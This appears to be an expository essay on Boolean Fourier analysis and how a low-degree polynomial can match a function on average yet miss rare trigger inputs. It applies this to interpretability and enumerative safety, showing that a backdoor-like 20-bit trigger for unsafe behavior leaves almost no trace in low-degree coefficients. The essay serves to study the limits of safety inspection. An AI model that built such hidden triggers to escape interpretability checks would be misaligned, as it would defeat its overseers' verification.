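# Low-degree Fourier concentration and behavior on rare inputs

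## What does it mean for a function to be concentrated at low degree?

The Fourier expansion, the main tool in the analysis of Boolean functions, writes a function of yes/no inputs (bits) as a weighted sum of terms, each involving some group of the bits. A function is concentrated at low degree when almost all of the squared weight falls on terms that involve only a few bits. Many functions have this property, and a fairly short polynomial matches each of them closely on the average input.

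Low-degree concentration is relevant to AI safety because a neural network is a function far too large to read, whereas a person could inspect a short polynomial that matched it. That inspection may not support a safety claim, however, if the polynomial matches the network only on average. Even a very close average match can be wrong on some inputs, and those may be the inputs that the safety claim is about.

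### Writing a function as a polynomial

The function f takes n bits x₁, …, xₙ as input, each equal to +1 or −1. A bit is −1 when some condition holds (for example, the prompt is in German) and +1 when it does not. The output is +1 when the behavior is safe and −1 when it is unsafe. This encoding makes multiplication useful because the product of several bits is −1 exactly when an odd number of their conditions hold. O'Donnell (2014) uses the same encoding in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, but concedes that using −1 for "yes" is unnatural as logic.

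A function of two bits already shows what an interaction is. Suppose the behavior is unsafe only when both conditions hold. Then

f(x₁, x₂) = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂,

as one can check by putting in the four possible inputs. The last term has to be there, because the effect of one condition depends on whether the other holds, and no sum of separate contributions from x₁ and x₂ can reproduce that.

The same thing works for any function of n bits. Pick one input a = (a₁, …, aₙ) and multiply together the n factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2. The product equals 1 when x = a and 0 at every other input. Multiply it by the value f(a), do this for all 2ⁿ inputs, add up the results, and the sum is a polynomial that agrees with f everywhere. No bit appears squared in it, because the square of +1 or −1 is just 1. So every function of n bits has the form

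f(x) = Σ c(S) · x(S),

where the sum runs over all subsets S of the n bits, x(S) is the product of the bits in S (and 1 when S is empty), and the numbers c(S) are the Fourier coefficients. This is the Fourier expansion. There is only one for each function: the functions on n bits form a space of dimension 2ⁿ, and the 2ⁿ products x(S) span it, so they form a basis.

There is a simpler way to find the coefficients than expanding all those products:

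c(S) = the average of f(x) · x(S) over all 2ⁿ inputs.

The Fourier coefficient of f at S is a kind of correlation between f and the product x(S). When f takes only the values +1 and −1, the coefficient is the fraction of inputs on which f agrees with x(S), minus the fraction on which it disagrees.

The formula works because different products are uncorrelated. If S and T are different subsets, every bit in both is squared in x(S) · x(T), which gives 1, so the result is the product of the bits in exactly one of them. Over all inputs, each of those bits is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, independently of the others, so their product averages to zero. Multiplying f by x(S) and averaging therefore leaves only c(S).

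### A three-bit majority, by hand

Let f be unsafe (−1) when at least two of three conditions hold, and safe otherwise. There are eight inputs and eight coefficients.

The constant coefficient is the plain average of f. Four inputs give +1 and four give −1, so it is 0. For the coefficient on x₁, count agreements: the majority agrees with any one of its voters on six inputs of the eight and disagrees on two, which gives (6 − 2)/8 = ½. By symmetry x₂ and x₃ also get ½. The pairs get nothing. If all three bits flip at once, the majority flips but x₁x₂ does not, so the contributions of the two inputs cancel. That leaves the triple. The product x₁x₂x₃ agrees with the majority only when the vote is unanimous, on two inputs, and disagrees on the other six, so the coefficient is (2 − 6)/8 = −½. The whole expansion is

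f = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The degree of a term is the number of bits multiplied together in it, and the exact degree of a function is the largest degree with a nonzero coefficient, here 3. If one throws away the cubic term, the low-degree part p = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) remains. This is how it compares with the true function:

| Conditions that hold | Number of inputs | f | p | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
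| 0 | 1 | +1 | +3/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3 | +1 | +1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | −1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −3/2 | 1/4 |

The polynomial p always has the same sign as f but never equals it, and at the two unanimous inputs it overshoots the range of f. Its mean squared error is ¼, the square of the coefficient on the dropped term. In general, the mean squared error from dropping Fourier terms is the sum of the squares of their coefficients.

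### Weight and tail

The square of a coefficient is the Fourier weight of its term. Squaring the expansion of f and averaging over all inputs gives a double sum of products c(S)c(T) · x(S)x(T). Every piece with S ≠ T averages to zero, for the reason already given, so that

the average of f(x)² = Σ c(S)².

By Parseval's identity, the weights sum to the average of f² over all inputs. If f takes only the values +1 and −1, then f² is always 1, so the weights sum to 1. In the majority example there are four weights of ¼, three at degree 1 and one at degree 3.

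For a fixed degree d, the tail weight is the total weight on all terms of degree above d. O'Donnell calls f ε-concentrated on degree up to d when the tail weight is at most ε. For example, the three-bit majority is ¼-concentrated on degree up to 1. This property is also called L2 concentration because it is measured by squared (L2) error.

Some familiar functions are strongly concentrated at low degree. When n is large and ε is small, the majority function on n bits is ε-concentrated on degree up to about 9/ε², a bound that does not depend on n. A decision tree with s leaves, which reads one bit at a time, is ε-concentrated on degree up to log₂(s/ε). For example, a tree with a thousand leaves has at most 1% of its Fourier weight above degree 17.

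A function that is stable under noise also has little weight at high degree. O'Donnell shows that if flipping each bit independently with probability δ changes the output with probability ν, the Fourier weight above degree 1/δ is at most 3ν. For example, if flipping each bit with probability 1% changes the output 0.1% of the time, terms of degree above 100 hold at most 0.3% of the weight. Flipping a bit reverses the sign of every term that contains it, so random flips often change the sign of terms that contain many bits. A function whose output rarely changes under a few random flips therefore cannot have much weight on high-degree terms.

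Not every function is concentrated at low degree, so this has to be established for the function at hand. The product of all n bits has its entire weight at degree n. A function with randomly chosen outputs tends to spread its weight evenly over all the subsets, about half of which contain more than n/2 bits. With probability at least one half, such a function has more than a quarter of its weight above degree n/2.

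Low-degree concentration is a much weaker condition than low exact degree. A function with outputs +1 and −1 and exact degree at most k can depend on at most k · 2^(k−1) bits, regardless of n, which is 12 bits when k = 3. Majority depends on all n bits, but it is still concentrated up to a degree that does not grow with n, because concentration allows a small fixed amount of Fourier weight above that degree.

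### The best short polynomial, and how often its sign is wrong

Dropping the high-degree terms might seem a crude way to simplify a function. One could imagine adjusting the remaining coefficients to make up for the loss. Bun (2022), in *Spectral Concentration and Learning*, a set of lecture notes, proves that no adjustment helps. Let p be any polynomial of degree at most d, with coefficients b(S). The difference f − p is again a function of n bits, and its coefficients are c(S) − b(S) up to degree d and simply c(S) above it. Parseval's identity for the difference reads

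average of (f − p)² = Σ (c(S) − b(S))² + Σ c(S)²,

where the first sum covers subsets of at most d bits and the second covers larger ones. The choice of p has no effect on the second sum, which is the tail weight. The first sum is zero when b(S) = c(S) for every small subset and positive otherwise. Hence the best approximation of degree d in mean square is the low-degree part of f, and its error is exactly ε.

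The natural way to turn a polynomial's output, such as 0.93 or −1.2, into a verdict of safe or unsafe is to take its sign. If f = −1 at some input but p is zero or positive, the sign is wrong and p and f differ by at least 1, so the squared error there is at least 1. The same holds with the signs reversed. Since the squared error averages ε over all inputs, the sign of p can be wrong on at most a fraction ε of them.

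The bound can be loose. For three-bit majority, it allows errors on a quarter of the inputs, but the table has none. The bound limits the number of inputs with errors, but it doesn't identify those inputs or measure how much harm f does on them.

Concentration also makes a function learnable. In the low-degree algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan, the learner needs only a random sample of inputs and their outputs. It estimates each coefficient up to degree d by averaging f(x) · x(S) over the sample, then predicts the sign of the resulting polynomial. The number of coefficients to estimate grows roughly as n^d instead of 2ⁿ. In Bun's version, with high probability, the prediction is wrong on at most a fraction 2ε of all inputs.

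### Why interpretability researchers care

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts. The parts of most interest are features, which are properties the network represents in its internal activity, such as a dog's floppy ear in an image model. Features often do not correspond to single neurons, because a network can represent more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition.

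*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, seems to be the earliest statement of a hope now called enumerative safety. The paper considers how anyone could be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate, and proposes that the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features" would be a promising tool. A complete list would allow statements of the form "for every feature in this model…", which would be a large step towards showing that the model lacks certain kinds of circuits (groups of features together with the connections through which they act on one another). The list might also reveal problems that nobody had thought to look for, since it would cover everything the network represents.

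*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) repeated the idea a year later and called it vague and highly speculative. An Alignment Forum essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, disputes the idea's premise. It traces the plan of checking every feature for safety to these two texts, and argues that the plan depends on a strong form of the claim that networks are made of features, a form it considers probably untrue. The assumption that understanding a model will help make it safer is also largely untested, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field.

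Even if researchers do have the complete list, features that are harmless alone can be harmful in combination. A feature for household chemicals and a feature for step-by-step instructions both belong in a useful assistant, but the worry is what the model does when such features are active together. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reports safety-related features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, similarly says that a satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the circuits in which those features take part. The work does not show that any of the features is useful for safety, only that many plausibly are.

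A model with one million features would have about half a trillion pairs of features and about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples. One million may be low, since Olah wrote in 2023 that large language models contain millions of neurons and probably many more features than that. A reviewer who checked one combination per second would need nearly 16,000 years for the pairs and more than five billion years for the triples. The number of subsets of every size is 2 to the power of a million, which has over 300,000 digits.

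Low-degree concentration seems to make the list of Fourier coefficients short enough to search. Suppose each of the model's million features is a bit that is −1 when the feature is active (an idealization, since real features are active to varying degrees), and f is the verdict on the model's behavior. If nearly all of f's weight were on degree 2 and below, the list would shrink from 2^1,000,000 coefficients to about half a trillion, which is too many for a person to read but few enough for a computer to go through.

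Parseval's identity shortens the list further. The weights sum to 1, so at most 1/τ² coefficients can have size τ or more. For example, at most 10,000 coefficients can have size 0.01 or more, no matter how many features there are. But many terms below the threshold can together hold a lot of weight, and a trillion coefficients of one millionth each would account for all of it. A list of the large terms is therefore a good summary only if the small terms have little total weight, which requires sparsity (few terms that matter) as well as low degree.

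Some evidence suggests that language models have both properties, in a somewhat different setting. *SPEX* (2025) takes a single input, such as the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", masks some of its six words, and records a number that measures the model's output. Each of the 64 masking patterns is a six-bit input, and the recorded number is a function of those bits, with a Fourier expansion whose coefficients measure interactions between words. "Never" and "fails" are likely to interact, since hiding either one reverses the meaning. Citing earlier work and its own experiments, *SPEX* concludes that functions of this kind are sparse and of low degree. *ProxySPEX* (2025) adds that the interactions are often hierarchical, meaning that when a group of words has a large coefficient, smaller groups within it tend to have one too. This makes it easier to find the important terms with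 few calls to the model.

These results fall well short of what enumerative safety would need. The "features" in both papers are pieces of the input, such as words or image patches, rather than the internal features that Anthropic hopes to list. Each expansion describes only one sentence and its masked variants, so a different sentence has a different expansion. *ProxySPEX* measures the quality of a sparse, low-degree approximation by R², the share of the function's variance that the approximation accounts for. R² is also an average. When all masking patterns are equally likely, the variance of f is the sum of all its weights except that of the constant term, and the R² of the low-degree part is 1 minus the tail weight divided by that variance. A score of 0.98 leaves 2% of the variance in the tail but does not limit which masking patterns that 2% can fall on.

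Olah noted that machine learning normally deals with expected values over a distribution, while a claim such as "this model will never lie" concerns the worst case, including inputs unlike any in training. The Fourier coefficients, the weights, the tail and the bound on wrong signs are all averages, taken here over the uniform distribution, in which every input is equally likely. Under another distribution, the same function has different values for all of them. The uniform distribution is also a peculiar choice for a million features, because it makes each feature active half the time, so a typical input has about 500,000 active features. *Toy Models of Superposition* guesses that a person with only a modest public presence is mentioned in fewer than one in a million tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that a language model reads.

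## How can a tail of a few millionths reverse the output on some inputs?

A short polynomial can match a function almost perfectly on average but get one input wrong, and AND is a simple example. In the encoding used so far, AND on n bits is −1 when all n conditions hold and +1 otherwise. The earlier example, unsafe only when both conditions hold, was AND on two bits.

The expansion of AND comes from the product that picks out a single input, here the one where every bit is −1:

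AND(x) = 1 − 2 · [(1 − x₁)/2] · [(1 − x₂)/2] · … · [(1 − xₙ)/2].

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each subset S of the bits, with coefficient 2^(−n) when S has an even number of bits and −2^(−n) when it has an odd number. The factor −2 in front doubles each coefficient and reverses its sign. The constant coefficient of AND is therefore 1 − 2^(1−n), and every other coefficient has size 2^(1−n). Bun's lecture notes give the constant as 1 − 2^(−n), which is wrong. For two bits that would be ¾, but the constant coefficient is the average output, and the average of three outputs of +1 and one of −1 is ½.

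AND has exact degree n, the highest possible, because the term that contains all n bits has a nonzero coefficient. But the 2ⁿ − 1 nonconstant terms have a total weight just under 4 · 2^(−n), which is 0.4% for ten bits and less than four millionths for twenty, so AND is nearly constant on the average input.

### A trigger made of 20 bits

Suppose a system takes many bits as input and outputs −1 when 20 specific bits are all true and +1 (safe) otherwise. The 20 bits might record whether the prompt is in German, mentions a certain company, contains a date, and so on. The trigger is the set of inputs where all 20 bits are true.

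None of the other bits affects the output, so any term that contains one of them has coefficient zero. That leaves the expansion of AND on the 20 named bits. Under the uniform distribution, the trigger has probability 2^(−20), or one in 1,048,576. The constant coefficient is 1 − 1/524,288, about 0.999998. The other 1,048,575 coefficients all have size 1/524,288, a little under two millionths, so each has weight 2^(−38).

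Keeping the terms up to degree 3 means keeping 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351 of them and dropping 1,047,225. The tail weight is

1,047,225 × 2^(−38) ≈ 0.0000038,

or about 3.8 in a million. By the standard of mean squared error this is an excellent approximation.

On the trigger, every named bit is −1, so x(S) is +1 when S has an even number of bits and −1 when it has an odd number. The coefficients alternate in the opposite way, so every nonconstant term contributes −1/524,288. The constant term is also 1/524,288 short of 1. The value of the truncated polynomial on the trigger is therefore

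1 − (number of terms kept)/524,288.

With 1,351 terms, the polynomial equals about +0.997 on the trigger, where the true output is −1. Classifying inputs by the polynomial's sign would therefore label the trigger safe, by nearly as wide a margin as for any other input.

Raising the degree helps slowly:

| Highest degree kept | Terms kept | Tail weight, in millionths | Value on the trigger | Value when exactly 19 of the 20 hold |
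|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.815 | +0.999998 | +0.999998 |
| 3 | 1,351 | 3.810 | +0.997 | +0.998 |
| 6 | 60,460 | 3.595 | +0.885 | +0.948 |
| 9 | 431,910 | 2.243 | +0.176 | +0.824 |
| 10 | 616,666 | 1.571 | −0.176 | +0.824 |
| 12 | 910,596 | 0.502 | −0.737 | +0.904 |
| 15 | 1,042,380 | 0.023 | −0.988 | +0.993 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The polynomial is negative on the trigger only when it has more than 524,288 terms, half of the total. This first happens at degree 10, with 616,666 terms. Most subsets of the 20 bits have close to 10 members (nearly 90% have between 7 and 13), so a polynomial cut off at degree 3 leaves out almost all of them.

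By the bound in the previous section, a tail of 3.8 millionths allows a wrong sign on at most three of the 1,048,576 patterns that the named bits can form. The degree-3 part has a wrong sign on one pattern, which is the only unsafe one.

### Why the terms cancel everywhere else

It may seem odd that a million terms can move the output by 2 on the trigger and leave it alone on every other input. The expansion can be written as

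f(x) = 1 − (1/524,288) · Σ (−1)^|S| x(S),

where the sum runs over all 1,048,576 subsets of the named bits, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of bits in S. On the trigger every term of the sum is +1, the sum is 1,048,576, and f = 1 − 2 = −1.

Suppose even one of the 20 conditions fails, say the first, so that x₁ = +1. We can pair each subset that leaves out bit 1 with the same subset plus bit 1. Adding the bit multiplies the term by −x₁, which is −1, so the two terms in each pair cancel. Every subset belongs to one of these pairs, so the sum is exactly zero and f = +1.

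Cutting the polynomial at degree 3 breaks up each pair in which S has three bits and its partner has four, because the cut keeps the three-bit term and drops the four-bit one. When exactly one condition fails, there are 969 broken pairs, one for each choice of three bits from the 19 whose conditions hold. The leftover terms all have the same sign, so they add up to an error of 969/524,288, or about 0.002. No input outside the trigger has a larger error. On most inputs the leftover terms have mixed signs and largely cancel, and the root-mean-square error outside the trigger is about 0.00007.

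The trigger therefore accounts for almost all of the mean squared error. The squared error there is about 3.99, and dividing it by 1,048,576 gives 99.87% of the tail weight.

The mean squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped coefficients, but the error at a single input is the sum of the coefficients themselves, with signs that depend on the input. The squares of the 1,048,575 nonconstant coefficients sum to less than four millionths, while their absolute values sum to almost exactly 2, the distance between +1 and −1. *A Brief Introduction to Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Cube* (2008) similarly notes that a function's value at the input where no condition holds is the sum of all its coefficients, while its average is the constant coefficient alone. If AND's outputs are 0 and 1 instead of +1 and −1, the squares of its coefficients sum to 2^(−n), but their absolute values sum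 to exactly 1 for every n. Osaki and Mori (2026) use the second fact in *Low-Degree Torus Approximations of the AND Function and ACC^0 Circuits*.

The degree-3 part retains a faint trace of the trigger. It takes its lowest value on the trigger, and each named bit has a coefficient of 0.0000019. But rounding the coefficients to five decimal places would leave only the constant 1. A search for coefficients of size 0.01 or more, like the one in the previous section, would also return only the constant.

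### Could a different polynomial show the trigger?

Results in O'Donnell's textbook show that no exact polynomial can capture the exception in a few terms. The exception is the difference between the system and the constant 1, which is nonzero only on the trigger. A polynomial of degree k that is not zero everywhere is nonzero on at least a fraction 2^(−k) of inputs. A correction of degree 3 would therefore change the output on at least one input in eight, and a correction confined to the trigger needs degree 20.

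The other result, known as the uncertainty principle, concerns the number of terms. If a function e is nonzero on a fraction p of inputs and has N nonzero coefficients, then N · p is at least 1. The proof takes only a few lines:

- Each coefficient is an average of e(x) times +1 or −1, so its size is at most the average of |e|. By Parseval's identity, the average of e² is then at most N times the square of the average of |e|.
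- Since e is nonzero only on a fraction p of inputs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares) shows that the square of the average of |e| is at most p times the average of e².
- Putting the two together, the average of e² is at most N · p times itself, so N · p ≥ 1.

With p = 2^(−20), the exception needs at least 1,048,576 terms, and it has exactly that many. A rare exception is therefore always spread over many terms, so it can be hard to see in a list of large coefficients.

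A polynomial that only approximates the function can have the right sign on every input, even at degree 1. Adding 19 to the sum of the 20 named bits and dividing the result by 20 gives −0.05 on the trigger and at least +0.05 everywhere else. The mean squared error of this polynomial is about 0.05, nearly 14,000 times that of the degree-3 part. O'Donnell lists AND among the linear threshold functions, which are the functions equal to the sign of some polynomial of degree 1.

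So low degree alone does not explain why the degree-3 part misses the trigger. The degree-3 part minimizes average error, and being right on one input in a million barely reduces that error. Writing down the better polynomial also required knowing which 20 bits to add. A polynomial that is close in value on every input, not just correct in sign, is harder to get but still needs far less than full degree. *Multiparty Communication Complexity of Disjointness* (2008) cites a degree of order √n for an error of 1/3 on NOR, which is AND with each condition replaced by its opposite.

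### From average error to error at one input

The same arithmetic gives a general rule. Let p be any polynomial whose mean squared error against f is ε. With n bits there are 2ⁿ inputs, so the squared errors sum to 2ⁿ · ε. None of them is negative, so no single one can exceed the total:

(f(a) − p(a))² ≤ 2ⁿ · ε for every input a.

The average squared error can be small even when one input has nearly all of the error. In the running example only 20 bits matter, so the squared error on any input is at most 2^20 times the average. For the degree-3 part, this bound is 3.995, and the actual squared error on the trigger is 3.990.

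For the low-degree part of a function, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a slightly sharper bound of ε times the number of dropped terms. The trigger meets this bound exactly because the dropped terms all have the same size and shift the output in the same direction. No other tail with the same weight on these terms could change the output more at a single input.

A wrong sign requires a squared error of at least 1, so this argument rules out wrong signs on every input only if ε is below 2^(−n), which is about 8 × 10^(−31) for 100 bits. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the running example, the signs are all right from degree 10, but the condition is first met at degree 12. Still, the threshold cannot be relaxed by much, because AND on eight or more bits, cut at degree 3, has a tail weight below 4 · 2^(−n) and the wrong sign at its one unsafe input.

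Complexity theorists distinguish bounds on average error from bounds that hold on every input. Osaki and Mori compare several ways to approximate small circuits by polynomials. The classical result, which goes back to Linial, Mansour and Nisan, bounds the L2 error under uniformly random inputs for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers. Osaki and Mori's own results bound the error on every input, using polynomials whose values are taken modulo 1, so that values differing by a whole number count as equal.

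### The same trigger on a function that varies

The running example might look like an unfair test, since its output is almost always +1 and so even the constant 1 would match it on almost every input. An evaluator could also detect the problem from R², because the function's variance is only 3.8 millionths and the degree-3 part explains just 0.13% of it.

That warning disappears if the function varies for ordinary reasons as well. Take three further bits y₁, y₂ and y₃, and let M be their majority, the three-bit function from the previous section. Now let the system output M, except that when the 20 named bits all hold it outputs −1 regardless of the vote. If T is the function that is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere, then

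g = M − (M + 1) · T.

The override changes the output only where the majority would have been +1, which is half of the trigger inputs, or one input in 2,097,152. Each change has a squared size of 4, so plain majority approximates g with a mean squared error of 4/2,097,152, about 1.9 millionths. Majority has degree 3, and the best degree-3 polynomial does at least as well, so the tail weight of g above degree 3 is at most about 1.9 millionths. The variance of g is almost exactly 1, so the R² of its degree-3 part is about 0.999998.

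On the trigger, this polynomial is as wrong as before. Multiplying out (M + 1) · T gives 5,242,880 small terms, with coefficients of size 2^(−20) or 2^(−21), and the cut at degree 3 keeps 1,985 of them. When the named bits all hold and at most one of the three voting conditions does, the true output is −1. The degree-3 part gives about +0.998 if none of the voting conditions holds and about +0.999 if one does.

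The coefficient on y₁ shows what the truncation loses. By O'Donnell's formula for fixing some of the bits, the coefficient on y₁ becomes the sum of the coefficients of all terms that consist of y₁ and any selection of named bits, each multiplied by the fixed values of its named bits. On the trigger, the true function doesn't depend on the vote, so this sum must be 0. In the full expansion, 1,048,576 contributions of −2^(−21) exactly cancel the ½ that y₁ has in plain majority. The degree-3 part has only 211 of those contributions, which leaves the coefficient at 0.4999. The polynomial therefore still follows the majority vote on inputs where the system's output is always −1.

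Any function of degree at most 3 with outputs +1 and −1 could replace majority as the base, and overriding it on the same trigger would leave a tail of at most 3.8 millionths. Comparing the low-degree parts of g and plain majority would hardly help an inspector, because no coefficient in the degree-3 part of g differs from the corresponding coefficient of majority by more than one millionth.

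## Which events can a tail of a given size hide?

The 20-bit trigger is a convenient example because its expansion is easy to write out in full, but the result does not depend on the trigger's simple structure. A small tail could also hide misbehavior on a list of unrelated prompts that has no description shorter than the list itself. The first consideration is the set's probability when all inputs are equally likely, which is the fraction of all inputs it contains.

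### Any event up to a quarter of the tail weight

Let f be a function with outputs +1 and −1 and exact degree at most d, and let A be any set of inputs, with probability α. Let g equal −f on A and f everywhere else. The two functions differ by 2 on A and agree elsewhere, so their mean squared difference is 4α. The low-degree part of g is the best mean-square approximation to g among polynomials of degree at most d. Since f is one of these polynomials, the low-degree part approximates g at least as well as f does, so the tail weight of g above degree d is at most 4α.

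A tail weight of ε therefore allows a reversal on any set of probability up to ε/4. If ε is 1%, the set can be any 1/400 of the inputs.

There is also a limit in the other direction. As shown earlier, the low-degree part can have the wrong sign on at most a fraction ε of inputs, so no event more probable than ε can escape it entirely. That limit cannot be lowered in general, at least if a value of exactly zero counts as an error. Take a function that outputs +1 unless three named conditions all hold, and in that case outputs the product of four other bits. If I is the indicator of the three conditions (1 when they all hold, 0 otherwise), then

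f = 1 − I + I · y₁y₂y₃y₄.

Every term in the last product has degree at least 4, so the degree-3 part is 1 − I. This part is correct wherever I = 0. On the one eighth of inputs where I = 1, it is zero and so gives no answer. The tail weight is the average of I², which is also one eighth.

The reversal also changes the coefficients very little. The product (g − f) · x(S) has absolute value 2 on A and 0 elsewhere. Its average is the change in c(S), so no coefficient changes by more than 2α. For an event of probability one in a million, this bound is two millionths. The 20-bit trigger changes each of its coefficients by exactly 2α.

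A real system is unlikely to have exactly low degree, but a similar bound holds when the original function already has a tail. Root-mean-square distances obey the triangle inequality, so reversing the output on A can raise the square root of the tail weight by at most 2√α. If the original tail weight is 1%, its square root is 0.1. Reversing the output on one input in a million raises the square root to at most 0.102, and the tail weight to at most 1.04%.

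So far this shows only that a small tail *permits* the reversal. The low-degree part might still reflect it. For example, if f is always +1 and A is the set where three named conditions hold, then g is AND on three bits, which has exact degree 3. The part of g with degree at most 3 is therefore right on every input, including all of A. Here A has probability one in eight, and the example leaves open whether a much rarer event can also be fully captured at degree 3.

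### Rare events have almost no weight at low degree

The indicator of A is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. (When A is the set of inputs on which a system does the harmful thing, this is the harm indicator.) By Parseval's identity its Fourier weights sum to α. The level-k inequality limits how much of that weight can sit at low degree. In O'Donnell's version, if k is a positive whole number no larger than 2 ln(1/α), then

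weight of the indicator up to degree k ≤ α² · ((2e/k) · ln(1/α))^k,

where ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. Dividing by the total weight α gives the share of the weight at low degree. That share is at most α times a power of a logarithm, so for a fixed k it shrinks almost as fast as α does.

For an event of probability one in a million, ln(1/α) is about 13.8 and the condition allows k up to 27. The table compares the bound with two actual events. One is the 20-bit trigger, whose probability is slightly below one in a million. In the other, a system counts how many of a very large number of conditions hold and misbehaves when the count is exceptionally high, with the cutoff set so that this happens on one input in a million. (The figures for the count are the limit as the number of conditions grows.)

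| Up to degree | Largest possible share of the weight | Share for the 20-bit trigger | Share for the high count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0075% | 0.0020% | 0.0025% |
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.020% | 0.030% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.13% | 0.22% |
| 4 | 12% | 0.59% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 76% | 2.1% | 4.0% |

At degree 6 the bound exceeds 100%, so it gives no information. At degree 3 it implies that, for every set of this probability, at least 98.4% of the indicator's weight lies on terms of degree 4 or more.

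### Why the shape does not matter

The proof is about random noise. Pick an input x at random and make a noisy copy y, in which each bit independently keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise gets a fresh random value. The average of x(S) · y(S) is then ρ^|S|, because each bit in S contributes a factor ρ. If c(S) now stands for the coefficients of the indicator of A, it follows that

the probability that x and y are both in A = Σ ρ^|S| · c(S)².

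High-degree terms contribute little to this sum. If A had a lot of weight at low degree, the sum would be large and an input in A would usually stay in A after the noise, which does not happen when A is small.

The result that rules it out is hypercontractivity. Averaging a function over noisy copies of its input smooths out its peaks, and a hypercontractive inequality measures how strongly. The version needed here holds for every function f of n bits (with coefficients c(S)) and every ρ between 0 and 1:

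Σ ρ^|S| · c(S)² ≤ (the average of |f|^(1+ρ))^(2/(1+ρ)).

O'Donnell first proves the inequality for functions of a single bit by expanding both sides as power series and comparing them. He then extends it to n bits by induction, fixing the last bit and applying the inequality to the two functions that remain.

When f is the indicator of A, the average on the right is just α, since raising 0 or 1 to a power changes nothing. So the probability that x and y are both in A is at most α^(2/(1+ρ)). This is called small-set expansion. Bun (2022), in *Hypercontractivity Continued*, a later set of notes from the same course, works out the case ρ = 1/3, where each bit is flipped with probability 1/3. After these flips, a random member of A is still in A with probability at most √α. If A contains one in a million inputs, this probability is at most one in a thousand.

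The level-k inequality is now a short step away. Every term of degree at most k has ρ^|S| ≥ ρ^k, so the weight up to degree k is at most

ρ^(−k) · α^(2/(1+ρ)) ≤ ρ^(−k) · α^(2(1−ρ)).

The right-hand side is smallest at ρ = k/(2 ln(1/α)), and substituting this value gives the stated bound. The condition on k is needed because ρ cannot exceed 1.

A system that samples its output at random has a probability of harm on each input, instead of a definite yes or no. Lee (2019), in *Fourier bounds and pseudorandom generators for product tests*, proves a similar inequality, with worse constants, for any function with values between 0 and 1 and for every positive degree. If the average probability of harm is one in a million, Lee's bound allows the weight at degree 3 to be up to 11% of one millionth, compared with 1.6% under the earlier bound.

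### Which events come closest to the bound?

The table shows a sizeable gap between the bound and the two examples, but most of it comes from constants. *A new exponential separation between quantum and classical one-way communication complexity* (Montanaro, 2018) shows that the bound is almost tight for subcubes, which are sets, like the 20-bit trigger, that fix certain bits and leave the rest free. For a subcube, the weight at degree k falls short of the bound by a factor of at most about 3.77^k, so no general inequality of this kind could be dramatically stronger.

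The other main case is the halfspace, the set of inputs on which some weighted sum of the bits exceeds a threshold, such as a risk score above a cutoff. A sharper inequality for degree 1 alone limits the weight to 2α² ln(1/α). Keller and Klein (2019) prove in *Biased Halfspaces, Noise Sensitivity, and Local Chernoff Inequalities* that every halfspace of probability at most ½ reaches this limit up to a constant factor. They extend the result to higher degrees for rare halfspaces in which no single bit has much influence, with a factor that depends only on the degree. The high count in the table is an example, and its share is larger than the 20-bit trigger's at every degree shown.

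Keller and Klein also prove a partial converse. If a set has about as much weight at degree 1 as its probability allows, then some halfspace overlaps with it substantially. The rare events with the most weight on single-bit coefficients are therefore roughly those in which many small signs point the same way. Even these events have only about 0.0025% of their weight at degree 1 when their probability is one in a million.

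### How much of a rare event does the polynomial get wrong?

A small share of low-degree weight suggests that the low-degree part misses a rare event. But weight is an average over all inputs, so a small share doesn't rule out that the low-degree part of the indicator is concentrated on A, where it could still correct the sign. Another consequence of hypercontractivity makes such concentration almost impossible for low-degree polynomials.

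Let q be a polynomial of degree at most k, and let its typical size be the square root of the average of q². O'Donnell proves that, for any t of at least (2e)^(k/2), the size of q reaches t times its typical size on at most a fraction

exp(−(k/(2e)) · t^(2/k))

of inputs. The proof bounds the average of a high power of |q| and then applies Markov's inequality (a nonnegative quantity can exceed a multiple of its average only so often). For a polynomial of degree 3, values above about 125 times the typical size occur on at most one input in a million.

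To apply this, take f of exact degree at most 3 and reverse its output on any set A of probability one in a million. The new function is g = f − 2f · 1_A, where 1_A is the indicator of A. The product f · 1_A takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and the level-k inequality holds for such functions too. Montanaro states the underlying noise inequality in exactly this form, crediting it to Kahn, Kalai and Linial. If h is the degree-3 part of f · 1_A, then

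the degree-3 part of g = f − 2h.

This polynomial can match the new behavior on A only at inputs where |h| is at least ½. The weight of h is at most 1.6% of one millionth, so its typical size is at most about 0.000125, and ½ is roughly 4,000 times that. By O'Donnell's bound, |h| reaches ½ on at most about 5 × 10^(−61) of all inputs. Since A has probability 10^(−6), the polynomial keeps the old sign, and is therefore wrong, on all of A except a fraction below 10^(−54).

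If the system has 200 input bits or fewer, the degree-3 part is wrong on every input in A, with no exceptions, because even a single input would have a probability larger than 5 × 10^(−61). This holds for every set with the same probability as A and every original function of degree at most 3, so the total failure on the 20-bit trigger did not depend on the particular trigger or function.

With more bits there can be exceptions, which tend to be extreme inputs. Suppose the system misbehaves only when the number of conditions that hold, out of 2,000, exceeds a cutoff a little above 1,100, which again happens on one input in a million. On the input where all 2,000 conditions hold, the degree-3 part is about −2.2, which has the correct sign. But nearly all the harmful inputs are just past the cutoff, where the degree-3 part is still close to +1.

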